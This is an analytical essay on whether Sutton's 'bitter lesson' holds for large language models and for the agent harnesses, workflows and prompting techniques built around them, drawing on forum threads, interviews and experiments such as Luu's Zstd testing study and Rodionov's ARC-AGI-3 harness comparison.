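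Companies are already using synthetic data while the argument continues. The Next Web reports that Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on roughly 400 billion synthetic tokens, and that Nvidia has released a synthetic dataset of about 10 trillion tokens, as many as the whole training set in the example above. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own output get worse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this happens when developers replace human text with synthetic text, but not when they add synthetic text to the human text they already have.

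antirez raised a harder question for charleshn. Suppose that reinforcement learning only teaches a model to select answers it could already have produced. In that case, antirez thought, spending more computation on it would be futile.

For example, if a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, it has a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. Training can reward that success and might raise the rate to 60%, a large improvement for a user who asks once. If the model solves the problem only once in a billion attempts, a hundred attempts have a one-in-ten-million chance of producing a success to reward, so training will almost certainly teach it nothing.

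porridgeraisin took the pessimistic side in a June 2026 thread, which The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) summarizes. In porridgeraisin's account, training with verifiable rewards improves a model's single answers and does little for its chance of success over many attempts, because it concentrates on solutions that were already within the model's range. But the range can widen if developers start with easier problems and let the model's success on those make harder ones reachable. A search program that produces candidates the model would rarely write can widen it too, and The Context credits such a program for the results of AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that repeatedly modifies and tests computer code.

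antirez hoped that better reinforcement learning would do for LLMs what AlphaZero had done for chess. cs702 thought this possible, but said that nobody knew whether it would work and that only the largest companies could afford to try. They did try. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever said in November 2025 that reinforcement learning was by then taking more computation than pre-training. He also thought that the age of scaling was ending, and *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* concludes that his remarks undermine the case for LLMs scaling to AGI.

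### Search, money and salesmen

lisper was afraid that it would work. In *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, lisper credited Stockfish's strength to its combination of search with a small neural network and was "pretty terrified" of what would happen when the big AI companies rediscovered the idea. LLMs were already impressive alone. If a simple search algorithm improved them as much as search improves a chess network, the result might be the general intelligence that people worried about AI had been warning of for twenty years.

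This is a more plausible route to AGI than scaling alone, and closer to Sutton's essay, which gives search and learning equal weight. The difficulty jeremyjh raised applies here too. Stockfish can search because it can score every position it reaches. A program searching through possible legal arguments or business plans needs a way to evaluate which are promising, and a bad evaluation method would lead it to bad answers.

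Other doubts were about money. godelski argued that one cannot buy one's way to AGI. Animats asked only when further progress would become too expensive, and thought that point might be close or already past. cs702's arithmetic gives this some support, because a model with ten times the parameters needs a hundred times the computation if the text grows in proportion. Financial limits are real, but people have been poor at predicting where they are, as an example from Animats shows. Around 2000, people expected the cost of chip factories to stop transistors from shrinking, since nobody then could have financed plants at today's prices of one to three billion dollars. The industry did finance them, and went on to make the smallest features by vaporizing droplets of tin with lasers, a process that Animats called a "horrible hack" and that had looked too expensive for years.

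The venture capitalist Martin Casado fits thrawa8387336's suspicion about people who can afford a lot of computing power. In *Bitter Economics* (2025), he writes that a direct consequence of the lesson is "systems that turn large amounts of capital into working solutions", and he takes Sutton to recommend brute-force computation over clever algorithms. This distorts Sutton's view. Sutton recommends general methods that can use more computation, and these may require very clever algorithms. thrawa8387336 added that DeepSeek had been "scandalous for a reason", presumably because its low reported training costs embarrassed those who said enormous budgets were necessary.

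### Sutton on language models

Sutton himself doesn't expect LLMs to win. In *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview of September 2025, he said that they mimic people, learning what a person would say rather than what will happen. An animal or a reinforcement-learning program acts, sees the consequences and adjusts. Sutton said that an LLM in conversation has no goal that would make one reply better than another, and that it doesn't learn from a user's unexpected response.

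Patel suggested that imitation could give a model a reasonable starting point, from which it would then learn by experience. Sutton rejected even this, arguing that a starting belief has to be about something and that the LLM framework has no truth for it to be about. When Patel brought up the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton answered that mathematics was different. He said that a system doing mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof, and that the work resembles planning, whereas a system has to learn about the physical world by encountering it.

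Sutton's concession about mathematics weakens his argument more than he acknowledged. When a checker can verify proofs, a model trained on human text has a ground truth to learn from, and imitating that text gives it the early successes that reinforcement learning needs. His argument is stronger against the assumption that the same method will work where nothing checks the answer. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a hostile commentary, accuses him of using words such as "goal" in senses that fit neither their definitions nor common usage, and of dismissing whatever LLMs do as not the real thing.

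Sutton was less dogmatic about whether LLMs are an instance of the bitter lesson than many people who quote him. He called it an interesting question. LLMs use massive computation, but they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make LLMs another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and lost. Rogers similarly thinks LLMs work because of the scale of human data as well as computation.

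Patel asked why developers couldn't begin with an LLM and add experience later. Sutton replied that one could always begin with human knowledge, but that in practice this had "always turned out to be bad", perhaps because people become locked into it. AlphaGo doesn't fit that "always" well. DeepMind's original version learned from human games before it played against itself, and it still beat the world's best players. AlphaZero then did better without the human games. Similarly, an LLM could reach some goal first even if a method that didn't start from human knowledge later surpassed it. Sutton also qualified the bitter lesson in a way that people who invoke it rarely mention, calling it an observation about seventy years of history that "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years".

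Sutton has been working on an alternative. In Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of a talk, he wrote that AI had largely lost its way and needed agents that learn continually. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, the obstacle is that neural networks often overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new, or lose the ability to adapt. Sutton calls this forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed, a former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts. Sutton thinks LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

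In the same podcast, Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake", which puts him in disagreement with both cs702 and charleshn. According to The Next Web, he argues that nobody can synthesize other people's minds, that any simulation of the physical world is tiny beside the real one, and that someone has to decide what data to generate, which brings human judgement back in. None of these arguments applies strongly to mathematics and code. Sutton also now has a company to promote, so benreesman's 2019 description of him as having no serious financial stake in the outcome is out of date.

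In the 2025 thread, FloorEgg suggested learning from the real world. tliltocatl answered that this was the most expensive source to learn from, and that a system for it already existed, "called 'humanity'". jvanderbot thought one data point every few minutes would be too slow. pizzly replied that people take in a continuous stream of sight, sound and touch. Sutton made a similar point to Patel, saying that an agent learns from everything it senses and that reward is only a small part of that.

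The June 2026 thread in which porridgeraisin commented was about another of Sutton's talks, *AI Creativity and Discovery*. Sutton divided discovery into producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. He argued that a purely generative model can do only the first, so it cannot detect when it has produced something new and valuable. dwd pointed out that Sutton contradicted himself in the talk by praising Claude Code, a programming tool built on an LLM, as a system that makes discoveries.

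doctoboggan had the best answer to dwd: Sutton was denying creativity to generative models on their own, without a surrounding system to test what they produce. musebox35 added that coding, where LLMs have had their greatest success, had never depended on generation alone. The Context concludes that Sutton is right about the bare model and overreaches when he extends the verdict to everything built on one. That seems right, and it leaves Sutton closer to lisper than his remarks to Patel suggest, since a language model combined with something that tests its output is roughly what lisper feared.

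### Forecasts and the effect of scale

charleshn was "pretty confident" in August 2025 that superhuman models in mathematics and algorithms would arrive "before long", and credited verifiable rewards for the gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad. By June 2026 Sutton's own list of systems that make discoveries included AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems, and AlphaEvolve, alongside Claude Code. All three work in mathematics or programming, the fields where charleshn had said that the method worked best. The Context explains their head start in the same way: checking a proof or running a program costs almost nothing.

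kushalc had placed the frontier for language models at tasks of 4 to 8 hours on the scale used by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025, so kushalc was probably describing tasks that models still mostly failed. Robotics, in kushalc's estimate, was about five years behind language models, even though the physical world also supplies data that can be verified.

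Measuring the effect of scale requires comparing models that differ only in the computation used to train them, with the same training method and tools. Between 2025 and 2026, companies simultaneously changed the size of their models, the reinforcement learning that followed pre-training, the synthetic data and the software around the models, so the success of systems like AlphaProof or Claude Code does not measure that effect. Progress since the thread is compatible with cs702's claim that human text was running short, because developers may have overcome the shortage with synthetic data, as cs702 proposed.

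## The lesson applied to software built around language models

Programmers call the software around a language model its harness, meaning the instructions, tools and fixed procedures that let the model do a job such as editing and running code. A harness might make the model draft a plan, write tests before the program, and pass the result to a second model for review. People add these steps because they believe good programmers work that way. If the next model does the job equally well without them, they start to look like the chess knowledge in Sutton's first example.

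Raykar (2025) made an early version of this argument in *Artisanal shims for the bitter lesson age*, telling developers that an AI product must "price in" the bitter lesson. Hacker News users had been arguing about it a couple of months earlier.

### Doubts in August 2025

In *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, anp asked how long context engineering techniques would last. Context engineering means choosing what a model reads along with a request. For example, an insurer's chatbot can't read every policy for every question, so developers write code that finds the relevant pages.

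jamesblonde expected that work to remain necessary for now. Some people thought developers only had to let models take in more text and improve retrieval, the step that fetches documents, as if retrieval were Sutton's search. jamesblonde objected that retrieval covers several different operations, such as looking up a database record by its key or matching keywords, and is not one general method. Context engineering was "just like feature engineering", because it turns a swamp of data into a signal that a model can easily learn from. Giving agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, more data and more models would not replace it. "The bitter lesson doesn't apply to agents yet."

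The comparison is awkward for jamesblonde because hand-designed features are what researchers gave up in Sutton's vision example. A developer can also give an agent all those kinds of lookup and let it choose among them. People then still supply the tools, but no longer the rules for using them.

softwaredoug's advice to keep proven methods and add rules came with a blunt reminder to product builders: "you're not a researcher". eldenring described much the same cycle less kindly. Better models might improve the article author's workflow in a year or two, and the author would add a bit of human logic on top and "claim victory". Both can be right. If the extra logic keeps helping, a product builder has a reason to keep adding it, whatever that says about Sutton.

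### Zmiev's dead workflows

By October 2026, Zmiev thought the lesson fully applied to agents. He argued that a larger and smarter model will outperform any workflow or domain knowledge developers put on top of a model. He went through recent models and named what each had made unnecessary.

| Model | What it made unnecessary, according to Zmiev |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Prompts with worked examples or requests to reason step by step |
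| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Meticulously crafted prompts |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Code completion, and tools that squeeze a whole program into one prompt |
| GPT-5.4 | Plan modes, spec-driven development and Ralph loops |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Special connectors for most websites and apps |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | "Reviewer" workflows and AI factories |

In spec-driven development, a programmer works out a detailed specification before an agent writes any code. A Ralph loop is a script that keeps restarting an agent on the same task. A factory is a fixed production line of agents, each with its own role and rules.

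The o1 entry fits Sutton's argument best. People had discovered by hand that models do better when prompted to reason step by step, and OpenAI then trained a model to do it unprompted. The reviewer workflow fits badly because it only saved money and contained no theory of how to program. A cheap model did the work and referred decisions to an expensive one, Fable 5. This ended because Opus 5.5 could make the decisions about as well at a fraction of the cost.

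Zmiev also says that workflows stay popular, or even become popular, after the best models have stopped needing them, and that each new workflow becomes obsolete faster than the last. He draws this as a graph but gives no source for its curves. He limits the argument to frontier models. He accepts that small models running on a user's own computer still benefit from many of these workflows, and that many guardrails remain relevant.

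### Months instead of decades

Much of the analogy holds. A harness often encodes how people think a job should be done, which helps at first but can later get in the way. Zmiev expects written rules to do harm because they cannot cover every situation, and argues that a capable model makes better decisions without them. People also get attached to their workflows, as the researchers Sutton describes did to their methods.

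The lesson is weaker as advice about what to build. Sutton compared research programmes over decades, in which researchers spent years on methods that rival methods then replaced. A developer who deletes a planning step after a new model release loses a few days' work and keeps the product. Suppose a harness takes 40 hours to build and saves a team 10 hours a week. The team recovers its time in four weeks, and if a new model makes the harness useless after six months, the team is still about 220 hours ahead. Even a short-lived harness can therefore be worth building, though its short life is a reason to build it quickly and keep checking whether it helps.

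Sutton's warning applies better to slower and more expensive projects. In *The Humanoid Lesson*, Davis (2026) reviews a paper by Berkeley and Stanford researchers on what database research should do about AI. An earlier paper, with two of the same authors, had predicted that agents would overwhelm databases with speculative queries, and proposed redesigning databases to handle them. The newer paper reports that agents now need far fewer steps per query, which undermines that prediction. Davis suspects that the newer paper's replacement research agenda is "a cope" too.

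### Do instructions make agents worse?

Zmiev's strongest claim is that modern models perform worse with these workflows. His main evidence is an experiment that Dan Luu describes in *agentic testing* (2026). Luu had OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, write a Rust implementation of Zstd, a data compression format. He compared 26 prompts, one of which added no instructions about testing. He also tried four "skills", files of instructions that an agent can open when it needs them. He ran each condition 80 times at each of two effort levels and counted the runs that passed all the hidden tests.

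The agents with no extra instructions scored well above average. Test-driven development (TDD), in which a programmer writes a failing test before the code that makes it pass, did poorly, and so did the popular skills. One popular skill increased costs by 26% at medium effort and 41% at the higher effort level without improving correctness. These results agree with Zmiev. But the highest score came from a five-point skill Luu had written in about two minutes, which told agents to look for places likely to contain subtle bugs and design checks to expose them. "Make no mistakes", which Luu included as a joke, also scored slightly above no instructions, and he warns against trusting the exact ranking.

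Luu examined the agents' work and found that they mostly failed to use the techniques he named. When told to compare independent implementations, they wrote the same implementation twice, with the same bug in both. Agents told to use test-driven development wrote twice as many tests but more often missed the hard cases. In the runs that called for fuzzing, which tests software with randomized inputs, only 10 of 160 generated sensibly structured inputs, and half of those runs found real bugs.

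Luu's explanation differs from that of Zmiev, who thinks rules keep a model from using better methods it has already learned. Luu found that a model tests badly and wastes effort when a prompt merely names a technique. In Luu's experience, a few sentences of guidance after looking at the work often help a lot. Luu does support Zmiev's point that advice expires quickly, since several prompts that had worked reliably with GPT-5.5 stopped doing so with GPT-5.6.

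Zmiev also cites a measurement by Kun Chen in which asking for TDD made agents worse. Earlier in 2026, the programmer Simon Willison had recommended TDD, calling "Use red/green TDD" a succinct way to get better results. In *TDD inside the agent loop* (2026), a Thoughtworks developer tested TDD on three small programming tasks. One model wrote the programs and another ranked them without knowing which had used TDD. The TDD versions ranked slightly lower overall and used at least three times as many tokens, although many of those were cheap rereadings of earlier text. The agents without TDD instructions designed the whole program first, while the others developed the design one test at a time.

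That trial was tiny, and a model did the judging. Zhi Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) changed four agents' prompts so that they wrote more or fewer tests, and found no significant difference in the final results. The evidence is thin but leans against Willison, and suggests wasted effort more than serious harm.

Zmiev's other example is DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. He says an almost bare harness called mini-swe-agent did as well as or better than the companies' own products on it. In the May 2026 thread *DeepSWE*, gertlabs approved of testing every model in that one harness, arguing that a model should be able to cope with unfamiliar tools. If Zmiev's comparison is right, a good general harness can be very small, but a developer can't tell from it whether a harness designed for one particular job would help.

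### A test on unfamiliar games

Rodionov (2026) addressed that question in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* and cited Sutton as one source of the idea that stronger models may need less of this help. Rodionov tested the same general agent, with two OpenAI models, on three benchmarks: 25 visual games whose rules the agent must discover (ARC-AGI-3), 106 labyrinths (AGI Maze), and 89 practical command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench).

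Rodionov then changed one instruction. Instead of working until it had finished, the agent was to stop and report whenever it met a problem or was unsure. No person read the reports; a simple script answered each one with a reminder of the goal and a suggestion to reread the task description if necessary.

Rodionov also tested a specialised agent on ARC-AGI-3. It had to keep written notes on how each game worked, its observations were sorted by level and attempt, and a script restarted the game after each loss. Rodionov tested the automatic restart separately by adding it to the stop-and-report agent. The scores below, in percent, reflect both the levels completed and the number of actions needed compared with a human reference.

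| Model and effort setting | General agent | Stop-and-report | Stop-and-report with scripted restarts | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 50.5 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 70.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 |

Zmiev could point to the two xhigh rows, where GPT-5.6 Sol with no game-specific help scored almost the same as GPT-5.5 in the specialised harness and used about a quarter of the tokens by Rodionov's weighted count. But the harness also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 21 points, so a developer who discarded it would have lost a large improvement.

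The specialised agent's lead over the stop-and-report agent shrank from 18 points in the first row to 7 in the last. But as a share of the stop-and-report agent's shortfall from 100, the lead grew from about 28% to about 76%. People who need a reliable system will probably care more about that share.

The restart script is the most interesting part because it gave the agent no new information. The agent already had instructions in its task description to restart after losing and to avoid restarting otherwise. Taking the decision away from the model still closed 34% to 60% of the gap between stop-and-report and the specialised agent. Having a script manage this one decision helped, whereas lisper had guessed in August 2025 that the right design would give a model search as a resource, like a pocket calculator, rather than have the search manage the model.

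The effects were smaller elsewhere. On AGI Maze, stop-and-report raised the average score in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.2 points, and lowered it by 0.2 points in the other. On Terminal-Bench, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3, with no clear direction. Each average comes from only two or three rounds, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

Rodionov concludes that supplied procedures still matter for these models. Zmiev says factories were arguably unnecessary by GPT-5.6 Sol, which the experiment tested. But the clear gains were in games, and Rodionov didn't build a specialised agent for Terminal-Bench, the benchmark closest to programming. The better agents on ARC-AGI-3 also used more tokens in every configuration, so the effect of better procedures can't be separated from that of extra computation. If the harness helped mainly by making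 the model think for longer, it was partly a way of exploiting computation, which is what Sutton recommends.

### Knowing what the user wants

A model may need help to do a task, or it may be able to do the task but not know what the user wants. Zmiev's evidence is almost entirely about the first problem, because the agents started with a settled goal. Zstd has a published standard, and gertlabs complained that each DeepSWE task has a single correct answer.

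Commenters in the December 2026 thread on Zmiev's essay raised the second problem. lapestenoire held that people must still supply context. Suppose a shop asks an agent to add refunds to its website, and the staff all know that large refunds need a manager's approval, but nobody has written it down. A better model may ask about approvals, but it can't work out the rule from the code. Davis likewise expects unwritten "tribal knowledge" to remain a problem, since it is about as hard for AIs to get at as for people.

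In the August 2025 thread, Nevermark took the lesson to mean that a company's AI would need only broad goals, such as higher revenue, lower costs and no lost legal cases. Such goals leave out many of the choices that matter to people. A shop's agent could serve all three by making refunds as difficult as the law allows, and the owner might hate the result.

cortesoft defended specifications because writing one creates shared understanding. That benefit doesn't depend on how capable the model is. If two managers disagree about refunds, a written rule shows it before an agent builds one manager's version. Zmiev partly agrees, since he thinks getting requirements from users is the one part of spec-driven development still worth doing. He even recommends a skill for it.

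win311fwg thought that specifications a machine can check matter more than before. This makes sense when agents write more code than anyone has time to read, but the check has to be independent of the agent's own misunderstanding. The Thoughtworks trial produced tests that compared a program's output with itself. In one of Luu's runs, an agent correctly identified the order of the bits as a risk and wrote a test for it, using a sequence that reads the same in both directions. Its program had the order backwards, so it could pass that test and still fail Luu's.
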